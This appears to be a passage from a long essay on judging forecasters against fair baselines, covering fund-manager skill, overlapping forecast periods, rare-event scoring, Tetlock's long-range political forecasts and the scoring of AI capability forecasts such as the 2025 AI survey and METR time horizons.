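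Berk and van Binsbergen give the example of Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years he beat the baseline by 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. They say the value he added rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million. They also compare managers with index funds that investors could have bought at the time, which they say earlier comparisons of this kind had not done.

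This is good evidence that Carhart's result does not prove that no manager has skill. It does not identify foresight, though, because value added also includes the benefits of diversification, which make up about half of the total in their 2013 draft.

Later data make the persistence Carhart found look less like a lasting ability. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced his findings for 1963–1993 but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018. They attribute the change partly to lower returns on the investment styles that had helped past winners.

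### The wrong shape, or the right one too late

Carhart's market-only baseline had the wrong form because it left out patterns that anyone could in principle have extracted from past prices. A simpler case is a flat line for a growing series, such as the shop's rising sales, but even a straight line that rises can be too easy to beat. Suppose an index that now stands at 100 has been growing by 10% a year and keeps growing at that rate, so that it reaches 161 in five years. A baseline that adds last year's rise, about 9 points, for each of the five years forecasts 145 and misses by 16. A forecaster who assumes 10% growth will continue then appears to have perfect foresight, although she too has only extended the past.

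A straight-line baseline causes the same trouble when change slows down. In Mueller and Rauh's conflict data, the monthly risk of a new outbreak is almost 40% just after a conflict ends and about 0.2% after ten peaceful years. A straight line between those points gives about 20% after five years, which is far too high because most outbreaks come soon after the last conflict. Compared with that baseline, a forecaster who knew only that the risk falls quickly at first would seem to add a great deal.

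A baseline with the wrong shape tends to miss in the same direction for long periods, often by more at longer horizons. A good baseline also tends to do this after an unforeseen shift, so the scorer should test the shape on data from before the forecasts begin.

Adjusting the baseline afterwards can erase the gain from real foresight. In the earlier example, Ada forecast 6 for the month when the level jumped from 0 to 10. Her squared error that month was 16, which was 84 lower than Ben's. A baseline fitted in hindsight can include a step in the right month, which nobody could have drawn beforehand. That baseline has no error, so Ada's gain over it is −16.

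Choosing a baseline after seeing the results can also make a forecaster appear to have foresight. Suppose she is exactly as accurate as each of ten baselines. If the tests were independent, there would be a 22% chance that at least one showed her significantly ahead. Real baselines resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but reporting only that test would still be misleading.

| Error | Effect on apparent foresight | Visible sign | Remedy |
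|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline older than the forecaster's information | Too high | Large gains just after changes, none before | Rebuild it from data available at the issue date |
| Noisy baseline | Too high | Forecast's weight falls as the scorer adds readings of the last outcome | Better data, several readings or a reliability correction |
| Better knowledge of the present counted as foresight | Too high | Weight disappears once the scorer adds an accurate figure for the last period | Report nowcasting separately |
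| Wrong form | Usually too high | Baseline misses in one direction, even on earlier data | Choose the form on data from before the forecasts |
| Price or crowd forecast taken after publication | Closer to zero, for good and bad forecasters | Price or crowd moves towards the forecast | Use the last value before publication |
| Forecaster included in the crowd average | Closer to zero | Average changes when the scorer leaves her out | Leave her out |
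| Forecast prompts preventive action | Often too low | Action follows warnings, and the event then fails to happen | Ask for forecasts under each action |
| Baseline chosen or fitted after the results | Either direction | No dated rule, or other reasonable baselines disagree | Write down the rule before the first forecast |

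## Working with few and slow outcomes

A sound baseline shows how much a forecaster gained on each question, but the scorer still has to decide whether the gains could be luck. That depends on how many separate outcomes the scorer has, and when outcomes take a year or more to arrive, there are often far fewer outcomes than scores.

### Sixty scores from five years

At the start of every month for five years, Ada forecasts how much an economy will grow over the next twelve months, which gives her 60 scores. But her January and February forecasts share eleven months, so a bank failure in one month affects twelve of her scores, and five years contain only five twelve-month periods that don't overlap.

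Suppose she always says 3%, the baseline always says 2%, and growth averages 2.5%, so the two are equally accurate in the long run. If growth over the next twelve months turns out to be y, her gain in squared error is (y − 2)² − (y − 3)² = 2y − 5, which rises and falls with growth. If one month's growth is unrelated to the next, two gains k months apart have a correlation of 1 − k/12, and gains twelve or more months apart are unrelated. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated gains whose average would vary as much as hers:

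effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n)(1 − k/12)]

Here n is 60 and the sum runs over k from 1 to 11, so the result is 60 ÷ 11.2, or 5.4. A scorer who treats the 60 gains as unrelated will find a significant difference between Ada and the baseline more than half the time, although there is none.

Hansen and Hodrick (1980), in *Forward Exchange Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates*, are among the economists usually credited with pointing out that overlapping forecast periods make forecast errors correlated. Researchers often accept the overlap to get more data. *Risk Premia, Market Efficiency and the Exchange Rate* (1986), for example, sampled 90-day forward exchange rates every week, so each period shared 83 days with the next.

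Overlap is a bigger problem when the forecaster's evidence also changes slowly. Financial economists long believed that dividend yields (dividends as a share of the stock price) predicted returns over several years much better than returns over one month. In *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005) quote a standard textbook in which the yield explained at most 2% of the variation in monthly returns, but 14% in two-year returns and 26% in four-year returns. They simulated markets in which the yield did not predict returns and compared the results with American data from 1926 to 2004.

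| Years ahead | Coefficient on dividend yield | Ratio to one-year coefficient | Average ratio in simulations without predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 2.98 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 0.521 | 3.99 | 4.32 |

The coefficients grow with the horizon almost exactly as they would by chance. An unusual one-year return falls within five overlapping five-year periods. Because the dividend yield barely changes from year to year, all five periods pair that return with nearly the same yield, so a chance match between the two is counted about five times. Even if returns were unpredictable, the one-year and five-year estimates would have a correlation of about 0.945.

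Returns may still be predictable. When Boudoukh and colleagues tested all the horizons together, two newer predictors were significant, one based on companies' net payouts to shareholders and the other on how much of their new financing came from shares. None of the standard predictors was significant in their simulations, even at the 10% level. So a forecaster who does well at one, two and five years on the same slow series may have passed only one test.

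### Separate periods, blocks and groups

The simplest remedy is to keep one forecast a year, such as each January's. That leaves Ada with five gains. If she were no better than the baseline and had an even chance of beating it each year, she would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five years, so even a perfect run is only modest evidence. The scorer has to choose January in advance, because picking the best of twelve possible starting months would inflate Ada's score. Averaging over all twelve starting months avoids the choice, but it raises the effective sample size only from 5 to 5.4. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, found that overlapping regressions are more biased in small samples than non-overlapping ones, so the extra data can even make the estimate worse.

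To keep all 60 scores and get a realistic margin of error, the scorer can resample in blocks. She cuts the record into blocks of at least twelve consecutive months, draws blocks at random (allowing repeats) until she has 60 scores, and averages the gains. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of these averages shows how uncertain the original average is. Drawing single months instead would make the gains look unrelated from one month to the next. Twelve-month blocks divide the record into only five, so the margin of error will probably still be too narrow, because resampling cannot produce a kind of year that isn't in the record.

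Questions about the same period can also overlap by sharing a cause. Suppose Ada forecasts whether inflation will exceed 5% in each of 20 countries, and the price of oil then doubles. If any two of her gains have a correlation of r, then n questions count as only n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r] unrelated ones. When r is 0.5, her 20 questions count as 1.9, and adding more countries would never bring the total above 2. The scorer should group questions that share a cause, then average the gains within each group and count the group as one result. The groups should be set before the outcomes arrive, because after an oil shock almost any question can seem related to oil.

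### A 2% risk

Short records are especially misleading about rare events. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Ada forecasts 2% every year and Ben forecasts 0.1%.

| Disasters in ten years | Chance | Difference in total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | Ben ahead by 0.19 |
| One | 17% | Ada ahead by 2.8 |
| Two or more | 2% | Ada ahead by at least 5.8 |

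Ada states the risk correctly, and Ben understates it by a factor of twenty. But in 82% of decades no disaster happens, and Ben ranks higher. When one happens, his score falls by 3.0 more than hers, which is as much as he gains on her in 156 quiet years. On average Ada gains 0.41 on Ben per decade, but she needs a record of 35 years to have a better than even chance of being ahead, and about 150 years for a 95% chance.

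*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* makes the same point about a 2% risk of a pandemic and warns that predicting no change "might do well, until it doesn't". Any tournament that promotes its top scorers after a few quiet years will tend to promote people like Ben.

The score is sound because Ben's small lead reflects how weak the evidence for him is. Someone who initially thought Ada and Ben equally likely to be right should give Ben a 55% chance after ten quiet years. The problem arises when the scorer uses a lead of 0.19 to rank Ben first and Ada second. To guard against this, she can calculate beforehand how often each forecaster would rank first if the other were right. Here a quiet decade is likely whichever forecaster is right, so the ranking is weak evidence of who is right.

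More places can substitute for more years. If 50 countries each face an independent 2% risk every year, a decade contains 500 country-years and about ten disasters, and Ben has a 1% chance of finishing ahead. This does not work for a pandemic, which would reach most of the countries at once.

### Questions that have not settled

A scorer who cannot wait for every outcome and grades only the questions that have already settled is using an unfair sample. Suppose that at the start of 2020 she asks whether each of 100 events will happen by the end of 2029. Each event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the ten years. By the end of 2021, six events have happened and those questions have settled as "yes". The other 94 are still open, because nobody can settle a question as "no" before the deadline.

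On the six settled questions, a forecaster who said 90% every time has an average Brier score of 0.01, and one who correctly said 30% every time has 0.49. Once all 100 have settled, their averages are 0.57 and 0.21. The early ranking favors forecasters who expected the events to happen. The question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday had the same flaw, since only her death could settle it early.

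The scorer can avoid this by waiting until a batch's deadline and then grading every forecast in it. To get results sooner, she can ask for separate forecasts of whether each event will happen by the end of 2021, by the end of 2022 and so on. At the end of 2021, she grades all 100 forecasts with that deadline, six as "yes" and 94 as "no".

Some questions are never resolved because nobody can find out the answer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has examined old long-range forecasts, notes that agencies may stop reliably measuring a quantity after someone has made a forecast about it. Naming a second data source at the start helps.

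We can score a forecast of a date before the event happens if the forecaster spread her probability over the possible years. If the event has happened, the logarithmic score uses the probability she gave to that year. If it hasn't, the score uses the total probability she gave to later years and to "never". For example, Ada gives 5% to each of the next twenty years, while Ben gives 18% to each of the next five years and 10% to anything later.

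| State of the question | Ada's penalty | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pending after three years | −ln 0.85 = 0.16 | −ln 0.46 = 0.78 |
| Happened in year four | −ln 0.05 = 3.00 | −ln 0.18 = 1.71 |
| Pending after five years | −ln 0.75 = 0.29 | −ln 0.10 = 2.30 |

After three years, Ben's score has already suffered because he expected the event soon, and it recovers if the event happens in year four. The scoring rule is proper as long as the scorer fixes the checking dates in advance. If she checks whenever something newsworthy happens, she reintroduces the bias towards fast events.

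A pending score tests only the part of the forecast that covers the time elapsed so far. Ada's score after three years tests the 15% she placed on those years, but not how she spread the rest. A forecaster who said "never" would be ahead of everybody until the event happened, for the same reason that Ben leads in quiet decades. The baseline, such as a constant yearly chance based on how often similar events have happened, needs to be scored the same way.

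### Twenty-five-year forecasts of world politics

Evidence about forecasts longer than a few years is scarce, because it requires somebody to have written down clear probabilities decades ago. The best-known political example, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, each for the next five, ten and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country and gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points.

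Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They compared the forecasters with two baselines. The first predicted no change anywhere. The second used the rate at which changes actually happened as the probability of change for every country, though nobody could have known that rate at the time. The table gives Brier scores.

| Subject and horizon | Experts in the subject | Other forecasters | No change | Actual rate |
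|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

At 25 years, the experts on nuclear weapons had a skill score of 58% relative to a forecast of no change, compared with 33% for the other forecasters. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The others gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference on borders, where both groups had a skill score of about 35%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists have no comparable theory of when borders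 move.

Quick adjustment cannot explain these results, because the forecasters answered once and never revised. They must have known something about which countries would change. But both baselines treat Pakistan and Sweden alike, so a forecaster could beat them by knowing which countries already had weapons programmes, and anyone could have learned that from a serious newspaper. The experts probably knew more than that, because they kept their lead over the other forecasters when the comparison left out the easy countries. A baseline that accounted for whether each country had a weapons programme would be a stronger test.

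The results also contain fewer independent outcomes than the sample size suggests. The experts' lead on nuclear weapons was statistically significant (p < 0.001) in a test on 126 results, from 42 questions at three horizons each. But the horizons overlap, since a bomb tested in year two counts at five, ten and 25 years, and most of the countries appear in both 1988 and 1997. Every positive outcome comes from India, Pakistan or North Korea, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The experts may have been better, but the p-value was calculated as though about two episodes were many independent ones. Some of the nine border changes were clustered too, with two involving Russia and two involving Serbia.

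The forecasters' 1997 estimates of the chance of nuclear war are a real example of the 2% problem. The experts on nuclear weapons put the chance at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. There was no war, so the experts had lower, and therefore better, logarithmic scores, 0.09 compared with 0.21. If a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, 3.21 compared with 2.63. Even if the others were right, there was an 82% chance of 25 years without nuclear war, so the outcome hardly distinguishes the two views. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scores for catastrophes.

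They also regret the coarse scale, which led forecasters to answer zero 65% of the time. In future they would ask whether an event will ever happen and, if so, the dates by which it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. Such answers would let a scorer start early. If a forecaster gave such dates for 40 unrelated events that she was sure would happen eventually, about ten should have happened by their 25% dates.

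### Substitutes for waiting

Some scorers use proxy scoring to estimate forecasters' skill before the outcomes arrive. It replaces the missing outcome with the crowd's forecast and penalises each forecaster by the squared distance from it. This works because most people's errors are partly random and averaging cancels many of them, so a forecaster far from the average is more often wrong than right about something the crowd missed. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill and lists them roughly by how closely they relate to it. Past accuracy comes first and comparisons with other forecasters second, ahead of people's behaviour on the platform, psychological tests and credentials.

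But proxy scoring can't detect foresight that the crowd lacks. If the crowd says 20% and Ada correctly says 50%, her penalty is 0.09, while a forecaster who copies the crowd gets zero. Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting whatever they expect the crowd to say, so it is a poor way to distinguish anticipation from copying.

Scoring against a later crowd forecast is better. If the crowd moves to 45% within six months, Ada's penalty is 0.0025 and the copier's is 0.0625. She gets credit for seeing early what others came to believe, though they may all be wrong. The scorer has to keep her forecast private until then, as with market prices.

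Another method looks for inconsistencies among a forecaster's own answers. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an AI system that puts the chance of Russia invading another European country besides Ukraine at 8%, and of its invading Austria at 7%. These numbers break no law of probability, but they imply a 7-in-8 chance that Austria would be invaded if any such country were. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, had an automated reviewer correct such inconsistencies for nine AI systems on 1,430 questions and measured how far the forecasts moved. The most consistent system's forecasts moved 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least consistent system's moved 2.04. These two systems were also the most and least accurate, respectively, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across all nine was 0.85.

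FutureSearch tested its own method on nine systems, several of them closely related, using past questions that settled within weeks or months. The company argues that the check should work equally well for 30-year questions, but nobody can confirm that yet. Consistency also doesn't show anticipation. As the company points out, a system that answered 50% to every question would be perfectly consistent. Ben, who applies the same rule every month, would be too.

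Consistency across time periods is harder to judge. If the risk of an event is steady, someone who says 20% for the next five years should say 36% for ten and 67% for 25. In the nuclear and border forecasts, most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this for the longer periods. That may be a mistake, or they may have thought the risk would fall.

Written explanations offer a third kind of early evidence. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as the use of base rates, in more than 55,000 explanations from a forecasting tournament. They combined the results into one measure of quality, which had a correlation of 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season, although accuracy in the previous year was a better predictor. They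 also compared each forecast's score with that of the median of the eleven forecasts before it, which roughly tests whether the forecaster knew something the crowd did not. The quality measure's correlation with this relative score was only 0.19, and 0.16 in a separate study. The measure was better at identifying weak forecasters than outstanding ones, so it is more useful for deciding whose forecasts to ignore.

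Intermediate questions are the only one of these substitutes that uses real outcomes, so they can reveal foresight that the crowd lacks. Suppose Ada gives a 40% chance that a country will test a nuclear weapon by 2040. The scorer also asks whether the country will open an enrichment plant by 2028. Ada says 30%, and that her forecast of a test would rise to 80% if the plant opened and fall to about 23% if it didn't. If the crowd gives the plant a 10% chance and it opens, Ada's Brier score on that question beats the crowd's by 0.32, twelve years before the main question settles.

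It is less clear how well success on such questions predicts success on distant ones. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, accuracy fell more slowly with time on nuclear weapons, where experts had an early lead, than on borders, where they had none, but this compares only two subjects. Forecasters could also learn the wrong habits from short-range success. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests that expecting things to change slowly may serve forecasters well over months but badly over decades. The scorer can credit Ada with foreseeing the plant in 2028, but must wait much longer to learn whether such plants lead to weapons as often as Ada thinks.

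## AI capability forecasts scored against what was already known

Many forecasts of AI capability settle within a year or two, so a scorer can test them much sooner than forecasts of nuclear war. Most concern benchmarks, sets of test problems on which developers compare their models. The best score on a benchmark usually rises until models can solve nearly all the problems, so a forecaster can do well just by expecting the rise to continue. The record is also short. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that the field lacks settled forecasts for checking calibration, and that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it.

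### The 2025 survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later published the results with them. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually confident about AI.

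Epoch AI judged the median benchmark forecasts to be mostly on target. It also listed the starting scores, but did not check how well someone would have done by repeating them. The last two columns of the table show that comparison, using the starting values first given to respondents. The revenue is that of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecast's error | Starting value's error |
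|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 |
| Combined annualised revenue, $ billion | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 25.7 |
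| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The respondents beat the starting value on everything except public concern, where repeating that value would have been far more accurate. But in late December, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher on two of the benchmarks.

Before respondents answered in January, OpenAI had publicly reported a score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, which was nearly two-thirds of the way from 55% to the eventual result of 80.9%. Repeating OpenAI's figure as a forecast would have missed the result by 9.2 points. The respondents' advantage therefore shrinks from 18.8 points over a forecast of 55% to 2.1 points over a forecast of 71.7%.

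A baseline between the two is defensible. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they did not count o3's score because the model had five attempts at each problem, while the question allowed one. The best score that counted had risen from 55% to 62% during December. Repeating 62% would have missed by 18.9 points, so the respondents beat this baseline by 11.8 points. A strict persistence forecast uses 62%, but a well-informed person in January would also have considered o3's 71.7%, so a scorer should report both baselines.

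FrontierMath is more revealing because Epoch AI separately describes the forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI reported a score of about 24% for o3, up from a previous best of 2%. The overall median forecast of 40% has an advantage of 38.0 points over the 2% baseline, but only 16.0 points over the 24% one. Neither group's median was near 40%, however. The median before the announcement was about 30 points below the result, and the median after it was about 10 points above.

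| When people answered | Median forecast | Its error | Latest score | Its error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | about 11% | about 30 | 2% | 38.7 | about 9 |
| After o3 | about 51% | about 10 | 24% | 16.7 | about 7 |

The overall median came within a point of the result because two groups' errors offset each other. People who answered before o3 foresaw less than a quarter of the coming rise, while those who answered afterwards overestimated the rise that remained. Both groups came closer to the result than the latest score available when they answered, but by much less than one would guess from the near-perfect overall median.

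### Who had seen the news

According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before o3 and 275 after. So about two-thirds could have seen the new scores, and the main leaderboard ranked everyone together.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before o3 was announced. Only seven of the 40 people ahead of him had answered that early, although a third of all respondents had, so answering late probably helped. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third despite answering on 13 December, which is more impressive than coming third with answers given in January. Her rank is still weak evidence of lasting skill because there were so few questions.

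The two groups are only a rough guide to what people knew. The organisers updated the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, and Epoch AI found respondents whose written reasons still used 55% as the starting score for SWE-bench Verified.

The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1, an earlier OpenAI model. Repeating 45% would have missed the result by 37 points, so the respondents' advantage over repeating the known score was 17 points, not 27. The old figure may also have contributed to their low forecasts. Epoch AI found another likely reason in their explanations, where many said they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. Those respondents were forecasting companies' publication decisions as well as capability.

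Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for AI in four areas. The organisers resolved three of these questions as "yes", for which the median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%. The average Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. However, Binksmith and colleagues had said in May 2025 that they would leave the 30% question, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Without that question the average is 0.141, so whether the respondents did better than saying 50% every time depends on whether it is counted.

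Many respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of these ranges that did contain it varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 77% over the seven questions. This suggests reasonable caution on most subjects, but the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes. A range can also contain the result because it is wide, which shows robustness rather than anticipation.

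People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results did not show which group had the better long-run forecast.

### Baselines that rise

Because scores had been rising, a harder test is whether the respondents beat a trend someone could have drawn when the survey opened. The trends here use figures from the survey's background notes, with model release dates where needed. They are constructed examples, drawn after the results were known, so they show how much the choice of trend matters but not who was right.

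On RE-Bench, the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.39, and the October version scored 0.61. Extending a straight line through these scores gives about 1.4 for the end of 2025, which is off by about 0.25. The respondents were off by 0.03, so they beat this trend, but by less than half as much as they beat a forecast of no change from the starting score. Two versions of one model are too few to establish a reliable trend, and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks.

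OSWorld also offers two points. The best score was 12.24% when the benchmark came out in April 2024, and 24.5% by the time the survey opened, roughly eight months later. Three ordinary ways of extending that rise for another 13 months give very different answers:

| Method | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 44% | 28 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | 56% | 16 |
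| Doubling every eight months | 76% | 3 |
| Survey median | 60% | 13 |

The respondents beat the first two methods and lost to the third. The S-curve is probably the most natural choice, since a percentage cannot keep doubling. The respondents' advantage over it is only about 4 points, compared with 35.5 over the starting score. A scorer who chose the curve after seeing the result could support either verdict.

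The survey gives too few figures to fit a sensible trend for SWE-bench Verified or FrontierMath. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 7 points in December, and a straight line at that rate would pass 100% before the following summer. FrontierMath was about a month old when o3 appeared, so its history consisted of scores near zero and one jump.

One way round this is to borrow a trend from other benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using

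score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The capability of the best models rose by an estimated 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the best score on a benchmark where a is 2 rises from 25% to 50% in the first year and to 75% in the second. If a is 4, it rises from 25% to 75% in one year.

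The method still requires a good estimate of *a*, which is hard to get for a new benchmark. Ho and colleagues caution that new benchmarks tend to look harder than they are, because almost every model scores close to zero at first. They also admit that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their general capability. To get a baseline for the 2025 survey, a scorer would also have to refit the scale using only results from before each forecast.

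### The revenue question

Revenue had a longer history than most of the benchmarks, and extrapolating its trend would have beaten the median respondent. OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) grew from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. At that rate, it would reach $18.2 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's grew from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and at its own growth rate would reach $6.3 billion a year later. With xAI's held constant at $0.1 billion, the total is $24.6 billion. That is $5.8 billion away from the actual result, while the median respondent was off by $14.4 billion.

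The advantage depends on the months chosen. OpenAI's revenue rose only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and extending that slower rate gives a combined total of about $12 billion, which is less accurate than the median forecast. But a cautious forecaster who looked at the whole year would have had reason to expect more than $16 billion.

The starting figure was also out of date. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue as of August, but respondents were forecasting in December or January. Their median answer was 3.4 times that figure. Applying the same multiple to Epoch AI's later figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives $21.8 billion. On this arithmetic, the old starting figure accounts for about 40% of the error. Most of the rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

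Cotra explains her $17 billion forecast in a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She at first blamed herself for confusing annualised revenue with the year's total, then realised that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected.

Here the respondents themselves worked from the old figure, which made their expectations about growth look worse than they were. Ben's case was the reverse, since he had newer figures than the scorer and so seemed to have foresight.

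### Time horizons in 2026

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can do. It times people on each task, then gives the task to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes 80% of the time, so it is shorter.

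The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* ran in April and May 2026. The median expert predicted that the 80% horizon would rise from a starting value of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model it had evaluated in March.

The predicted rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.18 doublings, and Mythos accounts for 1.05 of them. Most of that rise had therefore happened before the survey opened, though outsiders could not yet look it up. An expert who predicted 3.4 hours in April may have worked out how good the newest models already were, which would be skilful nowcasting. One who predicted 3.4 hours in late May could have read METR's figure, and was predicting almost no further progress.

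To credit anyone with anticipation, a scorer would have to split the answers at 8 May and give each group its own baseline. Unless METR revises it, the highest horizon can't fall, so the median forecast is certain to beat the old baseline of 1.5 hours. It will beat the newer baseline of 3.1 hours only if the final figure is above 3.25 hours.

Extrapolating a trend would have given a higher forecast than either. Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every four to five months. If the 80% horizon kept up that pace for the last eight months of 2026, it would grow from 1.5 hours to between 4.5 and 6, or from 3.1 hours to between 9 and 12. The median expert's forecast was below all of these figures, so by this measure it implied a slowdown.

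The final figure on a capability chart may not show whether models kept improving. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart ended with Mythos in May. If a forecasting question were resolved using that figure, someone who copied it from the chart on 9 May would get a perfect score because METR had stopped adding points, even if models had since improved a great deal.

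Cotra's forecasts for 2026 raise the same problem. In mid-January she expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, up from 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, then the longest on METR's chart. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. Her forecast was close to the lower end of the 25 to 37 hours given by the trend from Ho and colleagues. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she says that by early March her forecast already seemed clearly too low.

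She also forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale. The index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending the trend for a year gives 169.5. Even if her forecast is exactly right, it will show only that the trend continued.

Some of her other forecasts had no obvious trend to extend. She listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. In August, using two AI models to help check the evidence, she judged that AI had already solved the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and learned to play Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old, but had not organised a wedding. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

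That verdict is interim, and the early successes are easier to confirm than the failures, because a task not yet done could still be done by December. The tasks also came in pairs, and the harder version nearly always got the lower probability. Anyone could have guessed that organising a child's birthday party would come before organising a wedding. A useful baseline would be the probabilities that other people gave the same ten tasks in January.

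### A choice of curves

A trend baseline depends on the choice of curve as much for time horizons as for OSWorld. METR's usual trend is exponential, with the horizon doubling at regular intervals. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. Such a curve is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point, so it implies that the horizon would at most double after that date.

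The S-curve fitted the past data more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's curve. Ge and colleagues note that the figures are not strictly comparable, because the curves were fitted by minimising different errors. They also say that the data alone cannot rule out either pattern, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

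Results since then are evidence against an early ceiling. In January, Cotra's 24-hour forecast was already about five times the longest horizon on the chart, and by March it looked too low. A forecaster who beat only the S-curve in those months would have shown little foresight, because anyone could have beaten it by extending the exponential. The scorer should therefore report the forecaster's gain over both curves.

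### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, included numerical predictions for that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, compared them with events and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group later revised the estimate to about 75%.

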